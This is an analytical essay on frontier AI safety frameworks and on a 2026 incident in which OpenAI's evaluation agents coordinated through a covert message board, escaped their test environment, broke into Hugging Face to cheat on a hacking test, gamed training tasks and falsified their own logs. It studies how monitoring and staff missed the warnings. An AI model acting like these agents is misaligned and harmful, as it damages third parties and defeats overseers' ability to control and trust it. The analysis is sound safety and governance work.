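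Manipulation later returned to OpenAI's policies in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI (2026) published it in May 2026 to explain how the company's practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document includes harmful manipulation and loss of control among its risk tiers. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, but the new requirements seem to have led the company to restore at least some of what it had removed.

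### Safeguards that depend on a rival

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the clause as a response to changes in the industry. Anthropic had included a similar provision in a footnote to its policy in October 2024.

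There is a good argument for such clauses. If a careless rival has already given everyone a model that can help with a cyberattack, a company that withholds a similar model may prevent very little harm while losing customers to that rival. This argument holds only if the rival's model is as dangerous and as easy to use, which is why the conditions matter.

Two companies could follow such a clause honestly and still lower each other's standards. In an invented example, Alder and Birch each have a dangerous model and rate their own safeguards at 10 out of 10. Each knows its own safeguards fully, but companies keep some security measures secret, so each always rates the other two points too low. Each company's policy allows it to lower its safeguards toward those of a less careful rival, as long as it stays one point above.

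Birch's safeguards look like an 8 to Alder, which concludes in good faith that Birch has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards and lowers its own to 9. Alder's safeguards then look like a 7 to Birch.

| Adjustment | Rival's real level | What the company can see | Company's new level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's first | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Birch's first | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Alder's second | 8 | 6 | 7 |
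| Birch's second | 7 | 5 | 6 |

After four adjustments the companies are at 7 and 6, and each believes it is the more careful one. If a company underestimates its rival's level by *u* points and sets its own level *m* points above that estimate, its new level is the rival's real level minus *u* plus *m*. Whenever *u* is larger than *m*, both standards keep falling. This can happen even if neither company wants an advantage, unlike in the race model, where the teams cut precautions to win.

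Better information would stop the decline. If Alder and Birch let the same outside inspector rate them, *u* would fall to zero and neither would have a reason to make the first cut. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously could have the same effect, but the rival has no duty to open its files. A fixed minimum would also work, since neither company could adjust below it. The condition about overall risk might serve as a minimum if the company measures each change against the original level. If it measures each change only against the previous level, a one-point cut may never look meaningful.

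Anthropic's current policy handles rivals differently. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their safeguards, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

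These commitments can raise standards, but they do not cover the situation Anthropic expects, in which it has close rivals and at least one of them is careless. One careless rival is enough to release Anthropic from the duty to delay. If each of five rivals independently had a 90% chance of meeting the standard, all five would meet it only 59% of the time. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which does not oblige it to pause. It called the addition a clarification, because the policy had never stopped it from pausing.

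### Learning or normalization?

These histories allow a first try at the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed. They treat revisions that follow safety findings as a sign of learning, and revisions that follow rivals' moves as a sign of normalization. They also expect normalization to come with more permissive procedures and more entrenched clauses about competitors, and learning to come with stronger or more carefully qualified thresholds.

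The table shows the results of this test for the revisions described above and some smaller ones. "Competition" means the company cited rivals' behavior as a main reason for the most important change.

| Revision | What became stricter | What became looser | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Six months between full evaluations instead of three; no fixed safety buffer | Mostly learning |
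| Anthropic, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programs | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Learning |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Separate tracking of AI self-improvement; reports on safeguards | Clause about rivals; persuasion dropped | Competition |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Nothing | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Ambiguous |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Level for manipulation; fuller risk assessment | Narrower definitions of critical capability | Mostly learning |
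| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular risk reports; some outside review | No promise to stop alone | Competition |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Additional capability levels | Nothing evident | Learning |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Trust can request outside review and approve reviewers | Research threshold harder to cross; fewer staff guaranteed unredacted reports | Ambiguous |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Separate framework covers manipulation and loss of control | Nothing evident | Legal requirements |

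Several of these judgments could go the other way. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and in the same update it extended the deadline to six months. That looks like moving a limit after exceeding it, but the company said that the shorter interval had made teams rush and that more time would produce better tests. Both descriptions could be true, and the quality of the later tests would be better evidence of whether the extension was justified.

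The May 2025 revision is just as hard to classify. In the same month that Anthropic first put its security standard into effect, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to withstand. It argued that terrorists were more likely to misuse a model through a jailbreak that works for many users than by having an employee steal it. The argument is sensible, but the company also had a practical interest in an easier standard at the time.

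By this count, four revisions fit learning and two fit competition. This is weak evidence for learning, since six tosses of a fair coin will produce at least four heads about a third of the time. The revisions are also not independent, because the companies read and copy one another's policies. Counting the revisions equally also leaves out their most important difference: most of those that fit learning adjusted thresholds and procedures, while the two that fit competition changed what a company would do if safety and speed directly conflicted.

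The date of a revision is by itself weak evidence that a competitor's release prompted it. If rivals made twelve major releases a year at random times, a revision on any given day would have about a 63% chance of falling within 30 days after a release, even if the company ignored its competitors. The reasons a company gives in writing are more useful, but it can choose which ones to publish. Reasons that cite competition may be more believable than others, since a company gains little by inventing them.

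The test also assumes that a company is responding either to safety evidence or to competition. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite responded to both, because its own tests had become inconclusive and it expected rivals not to wait. OpenAI's 2026 document responded to legislation, which the test leaves out. The record does support the narrower conclusion that by 2026 both companies' policies said their level of caution could depend on how careful others were. Their boards and executives approved those revisions one at a time, whether or not anyone had planned the overall direction.

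### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

A stricter policy helps only if it binds the company. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined how much OpenAI's second framework requires. They used a method for studying how objects shape what people do with them. In its terms, a speed bump discourages fast driving and a wall refuses passage. They sorted the framework's clauses by whether each one demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or allows an action by OpenAI's chief executive, its board committee on safety, or its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff.

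Researchers who analyzed OpenAI's safety framework concluded that it requests some evaluations but requires none. They compared it with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk and found that OpenAI prioritized tests in only three, and only for some of the dangers in each. The number is low partly because the catalogue includes environmental harm and job quality, which one would not expect in a framework about sudden disasters. OpenAI also tests for problems such as bias and deception under other policies.

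Their conclusion that the framework "encourages" the release of models with medium capability seems too strong, because a lack of special rules for those models only permits their release. They base the conclusion on OpenAI's decision to delete the terms "low" and "medium", which the company said had no operational role in its preparedness work.

The findings about authority are more convincing. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the advisory group, decides its resources, and can approve or reject its recommendations. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", so leadership can decide without it. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. Coggins and colleagues discount this check partly because they believed that Altman still helped to lead the committee, citing the May 2024 announcement of its creation. However,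 he left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. The board is therefore a better safeguard than they suggest, although it can reverse only the decisions it hears about.

By the paper's standard, probably no voluntary policy would require anything, because the company can always ignore or rewrite it. The paper covers one document, not how OpenAI behaved. A company can still keep a promise that nobody could enforce, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to keep one.

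### A divided team and a paused model

OpenAI's 2023 framework had given much of the practical work to a Preparedness team, which was to run evaluations, monitor and forecast risks, and combine the results into regular reports for the Safety Advisory Group. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the company's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining" process, according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026).

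OpenAI disputes the *Financial Times* report, which the newspaper has not withdrawn. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides describe roughly the same arrangement, in which senior staff in existing teams each handle one kind of risk, so the dispute is largely about whether to call the result a team. In 2025, OpenAI had already described its preparedness work as spread across several teams, which suggests that the division began before the reported split.

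The Next Web makes a fair case for the new arrangement. A central safety team's warnings can be filed and ignored, while specialists who work beside the engineers may find problems sooner. But someone else now has to combine the specialists' findings. According to OpenAI's own framework, a model that is good at hacking and can also work alone for long periods might disable the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to detect every other danger. Two specialists could each test one of these abilities, report an acceptable result, and miss the danger of the combination. Jain's office could prevent this by reviewing all the results together. If it doesn't, the reorganization will have increased structural secrecy without anyone intending to hide anything.

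About a week after the reported change, the framework faced its most serious test so far when OpenAI concluded, on the night of August 6, that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and arranged outside testing.

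On August 18 OpenAI said that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time the company had paused any development over safety concerns. By then OpenAI had determined that Astra's hacking ability posed a Critical risk. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the attack had shown how urgent they were.

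The pause is good evidence that OpenAI had not come to treat every alarming result as normal. A test produced a worrying result, somebody with authority accepted it within days, and the company delayed expensive work while its rivals carried on. The pause also shows that the reorganized staff could still recognize a dangerous result, though they may have been using tests the old team built.

OpenAI did less than the plainest reading of its framework suggests. The 2025 text calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI let work on Astra continue wherever it met the new security requirements. OpenAI could plausibly reply that these requirements were the safeguards the framework called for, but that leaves the company to decide when its own safeguards are good enough to end a halt. Its new monitoring procedure is more exact. Staff must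 immediately pause the training run or test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. This rule is much harder to reinterpret than "sufficiently minimize", although OpenAI can revise it too.

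## Warnings before the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for ways to cheat on a test of hacking ability. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs more than six weeks earlier. After the incident, OpenAI introduced the 30-minute rule.

Nobody seems to have wanted the incident. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. That leaves open who at OpenAI knew what beforehand.

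### What staff saw and decided

Most of the dates in the table below come from OpenAI's technical report of August 26, 2026. The agents were supposed to work separately, many of them without internet access. In May they began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software, and the server became what OpenAI calls a message board. The company has not said who told whom, so the last column is partly inference.

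| Date | Warning | Who saw it | Decision | Who seems not to have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent used the message board, and there was forbidden internet access | An internal team that OpenAI does not name | None reported | Leaders who handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | Agents scanned the research network and used the message board | A monitoring tool, then on-call responders | The evaluation could continue | The same leaders |
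| July 4 | The server stopped working under the agents' heavy use | Monitoring systems, which raised an alert on July 5 | Restore the server | Staff restoring it, until they found the cause |
| July 5 | Someone had taken administrator control of the server | Incident responders | Take it offline, close the known flaws and rebuild it | Leaders, who did not grasp the role of the message board |
| July 7 | No new warning | Not applicable | Resume the evaluations | Possibly whoever approved the restart |
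| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI staff, as customers of Hugging Face | Ask whether OpenAI's data was affected | Both companies, which did not know whose agents were responsible |
| July 19–20 | Unusual use of credentials, then Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | A monitoring tool, then responders | Stop the evaluation and tell Hugging Face | The public, until July 21 |

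Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". Those are different failures. The responders noticed the warning of June 27 and traced it to a particular evaluation. They saw that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not say why they gave this advice.

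Stopping that run would probably not have been enough. OpenAI paused evaluations after July 5, but the break-in came from new runs in which agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined those runs for the research organizations METR and Redwood Research. The earliest run in its data began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7, and by OpenAI's timeline agents were back on the internet about three hours later. A longer halt might have prevented the break-in if somebody had used it to work out why the agents kept looking for ways out. The case for one was much easier to see for someone who knew about the events of May, June and July together.

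OpenAI described its failure slightly differently in two documents on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it used "should" instead of "could", which admits a mistake rather than only a missed opportunity.

### Structural secrecy

OpenAI's explanation closely fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy. The company writes that in early July, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response." But one of its teams had seen an agent use a message board in late May, and its on-call staff had identified one on June 27.

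The way companies classify problems may explain some of this. An agent taking over a server is a security problem, but agents with separate tasks organizing among themselves is an alignment problem, meaning that the models are doing something their developers did not want. OpenAI writes that such behavior does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The responders on July 5 did sensible security work by removing exposed credentials and blocking the route the agents had used to gain control, and the company told the server software's maker about the flaw. An alignment researcher might also have asked why the agents had cooperated, and expected them to cooperate again.

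On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced a break-in that the company attributed to an autonomous AI agent. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI's responders had found that agents had taken over one of its own servers. Yet OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer worried about its data, and it connected the two events only after another alert on July 19. Someone who knew the whole history would probably have wondered sooner whether they were related.

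But the responders of June 27 and the leaders of July 5 seem to have worked in the same part of the company, so the responders had eight days to pass their finding up a single reporting line. "Not apparent" could mean that the leaders never received the June finding, or that they received it and did not see why it mattered. The June incident ticket and a list of the people who opened it would help show which happened, and state investigators could ask for both. OpenAI has also not said whether the team that noticed the message board in May told anyone.

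### Production pressure

There is less evidence that production pressure shaped these decisions. Evaluations resumed two days after responders discovered the takeover, which was quick for an incident that nobody yet understood. OpenAI also used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the evaluations that led to the break-in. This monitoring is expensive, so leaving out the evaluations probably saved money and chips. There is also evidence of general commercial pressure. The Next Web described that summer's reorganization of OpenAI's safety staff as streamlining ahead of the company's first public sale of shares.

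None of this shows that anyone hurried the restart on July 7. OpenAI's account mentions no deadline for the evaluations. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that the company did not intend to release, so no customer was waiting for it. The prototype might still have contributed to a later product, for example by generating training data, but Wijk and colleagues were not asked to look into that. Researchers waiting for results can be as impatient as customers, and the messages requesting the restart would show whether they were.

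The training pause in August is ambiguous evidence about why OpenAI restarted so quickly in July. OpenAI writes that its response to the incident came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research", so it could tolerate delay once it took the danger seriously. This suggests that the July restart came more from ignorance of the danger than from haste. But the company may have been willing to accept a delay of that size only after a public embarrassment.

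### False assurance

OpenAI had better reasons than NASA to trust its safeguards, since it had tested and validated the environment in which the agents ran. Anyone who checked the rebuilt server's logs on the afternoon of July 6 would also have had some reason to think the repair had succeeded, because three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the server had failed that day.

Relying on that environment was circular, however, because OpenAI ran the evaluation to learn how good its models were at hacking, but needed to know this already to decide how strong the environment had to be. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that experts thought the models might have crossed into a category of risk for which OpenAI's own policy required a pause in development. If so, OpenAI was testing dangerous models in an environment built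 for weaker ones.

The June 27 alert may have seemed less alarming because the agents were taking a hacking test. On an ordinary office network, a scan like the one the monitoring tool detected would suggest an intruder. OpenAI's responders found that the scan came from the agents, and having an explanation may have reassured them. Engineers working on the shuttle's boosters were similarly more willing to fly with eroded O-rings once they could explain the erosion.

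No record is available of how the responders reasoned. Agents had reached the internet several times since May without causing any harm that OpenAI knew of. If the responders wrote in the June 27 ticket that staff had seen this before and it had caused no harm, that would be strong evidence of both false assurance and normalization. If they wrote that the agents could not get out of the container, they had trusted it too much.

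### What the training had rewarded

OpenAI had also unintentionally taught the agents some of the behavior involved. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in the setup, obtained the original, copied it, and received a high score. Training then made that kind of behavior more likely because it had scored well, just as thumbs-up ratings helped make ChatGPT flatter users in 2025.

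After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning that its models had written during training. It found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had both increased over the training runs that contributed to the main model. The overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

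OpenAI had deliberately trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Both traits are useful in a product, and the company notes that developers sometimes want clever shortcuts, which makes it hard to say where cheating begins. OpenAI did not intend the combination that appeared in July, but part of it was foreseeable, because the company had been publishing research for a decade on models that game their scores.

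The evaluation brought out the same habits because many of its problems may have had no solution. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 problems, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board in July. An unsolved problem was thus more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. The list of unsolved problems was available before the incident, and somebody could have removed them or given agents a way to report that a task was impossible.

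Wiping the server in early July deleted the agents' messages but could not undo their training. The model that led the break-in had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. The late-May observation may therefore have mattered more than any later warning. If the people running the training had known of it, they could have closed the loophole while the model was still learning to use it.

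### What employees said

In August 2026, some OpenAI employees told *Wired* that the pressure to ship products was crowding out safety. They were well placed to know what people at OpenAI were rewarded for, but their general complaint doesn't show why the on-call staff let the June evaluation continue.

David Robinson made a broader argument when he resigned from OpenAI that autumn, in an October 3 essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The essay followed reports that OpenAI had dismissed three other safety researchers.

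Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. He wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wanted safeguards closer to those used in nuclear power and aviation.

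Suppose a company runs 50 risky evaluations a year, and each has a 2% chance of ending in an escape. The chance of at least one escape during the year is then 64% (1 − 0.98^50). No one intends an escape, but an executive who knows the rate and keeps to the schedule has accepted that one will probably happen.

Robinson's argument only partly fits the Hugging Face incident, because iterative deployment usually refers to products and the main model here was an internal prototype. But OpenAI seems to have treated its test environment the same way, fixing the flaws that agents had found and then running the agents again. Robinson's job also put him in a better position to judge the pace of launches than the decisions of on-call security staff. Still, his criticism deserves more weight than an outsider's would, because he signed his name to it and had helped write the safety process he was criticizing.

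He had other evidence that the problem was not confined to one month. A Chinese summary of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, reports that OpenAI's defenses failed again after it had strengthened them. Monitoring software raised an alarm, but staff took two and a half hours to shut down the run. If the 30-minute rule already applied to that run, they exceeded the limit by two hours. Structural secrecy cannot explain the delay if the alarm reached the right people.

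According to the same summary, Robinson wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Such people would probably help, though NASA and Boeing employed many of them and still had fatal accidents.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The August pause supports the claim about slowing down, but the July incident, which OpenAI had written "should never have occurred", is hard to reconcile with the claim that it was keeping its models manageable.

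The company's more substantial reply is to write clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. This suggests that the people on call in June had no clear guidance on these points. Hugging Face also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true, but the company improved its monitors with this incident in mind, so they ought to catch it. An earlier alert would have helped only if the person who received it had decided differently from the responders on June 27.

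### What the outside investigators examined

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behavior, not the decisions of its staff. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main message board, and that about 700 of those agents had taken part in the attack. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which covered

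- the models involved;
- their instructions;
- the sequence of events;
- the agents' reasoning;
- attempts at concealment;
- cooperation between agents; and
- whether the evaluation itself had contributed.

The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behavior arose in training, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. It also excluded checking the claims in OpenAI's report. The record of warnings in the table therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own account.

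The period under review was also short. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI set it at June 26 to July 13, but that nearly everything they reviewed was from July 7 or later. They saw one transcript from before the server was wiped. The late-May observation came a month before the official period began. The June 27 alert fell within that period, but none of the seven questions was about why responders had let the evaluation continue.

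Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. Several said that the models involved had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. They said this in late July or August, after the company had gone back through its records, so they may not have known it in May. The published report does not make clear when they learned it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They also acknowledge that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their wording and redactions. One reader of a forum copy objected that OpenAI had so much editorial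 control that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense".

The report contains many findings that embarrass OpenAI, including agents' efforts to falsify the logs of their own actions. The choice of questions limited the report more than the redactions did. To learn why OpenAI missed its chances, an investigator would have to interview the team that saw the message board in May, the people on call on June 27 and whoever approved the restart on July 7. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing those decisions itself.

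## When someone did decide

People at OpenAI made decisions at every step that led to the Hugging Face break-in, including letting one evaluation continue and restarting others ten days later. An explanation that focuses on what those people did not know can obscure their decisions. Some critics think this is a fault in the whole approach, because powerful people benefit when no one seems responsible for a harm. These critics would start by asking who could have stopped the harm.

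### The amoral calculator

In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three views of companies that break rules. A "political citizen" disobeys a rule that its managers think is unreasonable. An incompetent organization breaks rules because its managers misunderstand them or supervise badly. An "amoral calculator" breaks a rule whenever doing so is profitable. Regulators who see companies as political citizens will negotiate, those who see them as incompetent will give advice, and those who see them as amoral calculators will punish.

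An amoral calculator breaks a rule if

gain > probability of getting caught × penalty.

Suppose a company would earn an extra $40 million by skipping a test and launching early, and a regulator has a 5% chance of finding out. A fine of $200 million then costs the company only $10 million on average, so it skips the test. The fine would have to exceed $800 million to change the decision.

Vaughan writes in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that two famous cases made this picture popular. In one, executives who had fixed the prices of heavy electrical equipment admitted they had known it was illegal. In the other, documents at Ford compared the cost of a safer design with the value of the lives it would save. The Ford case is weaker than its reputation suggests, because the legal scholar Gary Schwartz later showed that the best-known document was an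 analysis for the government and covered cars in general, not just the Ford Pinto.

There is little broader evidence for the calculator. Vaughan cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs and benefits. People seldom write such calculations down, so the true number may be higher, and public bodies may calculate less than companies do. But Scholz (1997) himself reported that American workplaces became safer after inspectors imposed a penalty, and that the size of the penalty made little difference. If managers had been weighing costs against benefits, larger fines should have improved safety more, so a fine may work mostly by getting managers' attention.

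### Two readings of the same evening

Vaughan rejected the "amoral calculator" explanation of the Challenger launch, but Charles Perrow thought she attributed to culture what was really an exercise of power. In his view, engineers objected to the launch and managers used their authority to overrule them. Perrow is known for his theory of "normal accidents", which become almost inevitable when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and leave no time to recover. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) notes that he did not count Challenger as one.

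The events of that evening strongly support him. According to Columbia Magazine, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers harshly attacked the analysis, and Thiokol asked for a break from the conference call. Roger Boisjoly recalled that during the break, a senior executive told Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then supported the launch. He later told the presidential commission that Thiokol normally had to prove it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove it was not. Someone who shifts the burden of proof in this way can overrule an engineer without refuting the engineer's argument.

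Allinson also points to earlier decisions. NASA had picked Thiokol's booster although its design ranked last of four on engineering, and had decided to fly without an escape system for the crew. Senior managers also testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known that Thiokol's engineers objected. They risked nothing by saying so after the disaster. If their testimony was true, the people with the most authority lacked the information, which also supports Vaughan's account. Allinson answers that the managers below them should have passed it on, whatever the rules required.

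In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) explains that she began with the calculator picture and chose Challenger as an example of misconduct. She changed her mind after finding that NASA's procedures had allowed three of the most controversial apparent rule violations. Her claim that nobody broke the rules is too strong, since Marshall had not reported its launch constraint to the next level of management. But she also found that the public record was biased, because fifteen working engineers took part in the call and the commission took testimony only from the seven who had opposed the launch.

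The 34 participants were in Utah, Alabama and Florida, with no video link. While Thiokol was off the line, participants at the other sites could not hear its engineers still objecting, and the engineers did not know that others expected the launch to be called off. In Vaughan's account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers ended the evening expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe, and the exception had said nothing on the call.

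Vaughan does account for power, but mostly in earlier decisions. Politicians and NASA's leaders had agreed that the shuttle would largely pay for itself, which put pressure on the schedule for years. She argues that they intended no harm either. When she sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, Boisjoly objected: "You make us sound like puppets."

Perrow and Vaughan agree that managers overruled engineers, but they disagree about what the managers expected. Someone can use power and still sincerely believe that the result will be safe. Perrow was right that identifiable people decided, but Vaughan has better evidence about what they believed.

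Power also affects who writes the explanation. Dekker and Nyce (2013), in *There is safety in power, or power in safety*, quote Perrow's observation that an investigation usually begins by suspecting the operator, because blaming the design would mean expensive repairs and blaming management would threaten the people in charge. Silbey (2009) gives the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where a 2005 accident killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP listed tired workers among the root causes. An independent panel asked why they were tired, and found that managers had relied on routine overtime instead of hiring more staff. The panel used the phrase "safety culture" more than 390 times and still said safety was the responsibility of BP's board, so talking about culture need not excuse the people at the top.

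### Arranging not to know

Some people lack information because they deliberately avoided it. The sociologist Linsey McGoey uses the term "strategic ignorance" for the ways people create or exploit gaps in knowledge, often to avoid blame. An executive who can truthfully say "nobody told me" is safer than one who has to lie. Willful blindness is the everyday version, as when the executive at the invented company told an analyst not to bother charting the testing times.

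Executives at the invented AI company could arrange not to know in several ways:

- They could leave out the one test whose result might oblige them to stop a launch.
- They could ask for a separate one-page summary of each release, so that no document compares the five.
- They could discuss bad results only by phone.
- They could promote people who bring good news and move the others to different work.

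Each of these could have an innocent explanation, such as a wish for shorter reports. One way to tell is to check whether bad news is missing or delayed more often than good news. A company that is too busy to collect figures will miss good news about as often as bad. If good test results reach the chief executive in a day and bad ones take a month, somebody is probably filtering them.

Leaders can also make themselves less informed without wanting to. In a passage that Allinson uses against her, Vaughan wrote that top NASA officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system" by cutting its staff and testing requirements. The wish to save money is enough to explain the cuts. But some of the secrecy that Vaughan calls structural resulted from a choice, because those officials had cut the staff whose job was to uncover what it hid.

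"No one chose this" is therefore an excuse from someone who was supposed to assess the combined effect of the steps, turned down an offer to assess it, or continued after a clear warning. It is usually a fair explanation from someone who saw only one step. Naming a culprit can also be an excuse, as when BP blamed its tired workers.

### A week to test GPT-4o

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model whose flattering update it had to withdraw a year later. Futurism, citing *The Washington Post*, wrote that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing into one week to meet the launch date. Members of the safety team said they felt pressured to rush tests meant to prevent catastrophic harm, and employees protested. One unnamed person said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

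That verdict came from one source, not the company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. An unnamed member of the Preparedness team said that dry runs had left enough time for the testing, but agreed that it had been squeezed and added, "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

Someone set the launch date, and someone kept to it after employees complained, so the short schedule was a decision. The party is weak evidence, because companies book parties in advance and can cancel them. It is harder to tell whether anyone knowingly accepted more danger. If the dry runs used an earlier version of the model, they would have saved test setup time but could not have shown what the final version could do.

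The GPT-4o schedule also helps explain how OpenAI's testing shrank from six months for GPT-4 to a few days for o3. If the reported periods are comparable, most of the drop had happened by May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, and staff had noticed it and argued about it. That looks less like the slow drift at the invented company, where no single cut was big enough to start an argument. The periods may not be comparable, since the six months could include work that nobody counted in GPT-4o's week. But anyone who had heard "let's not do it again" in 2024 almost certainly knew about the problem when testers had only days for o3 the following spring.

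### Three dismissals

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The newspaper reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

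The researchers replied in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and give a separate explanation for each person:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Company policies were still taking shape at the time, and he tried to follow them as they stood.
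- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She later asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

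OpenAI disputed their account on October 9. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no further details. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

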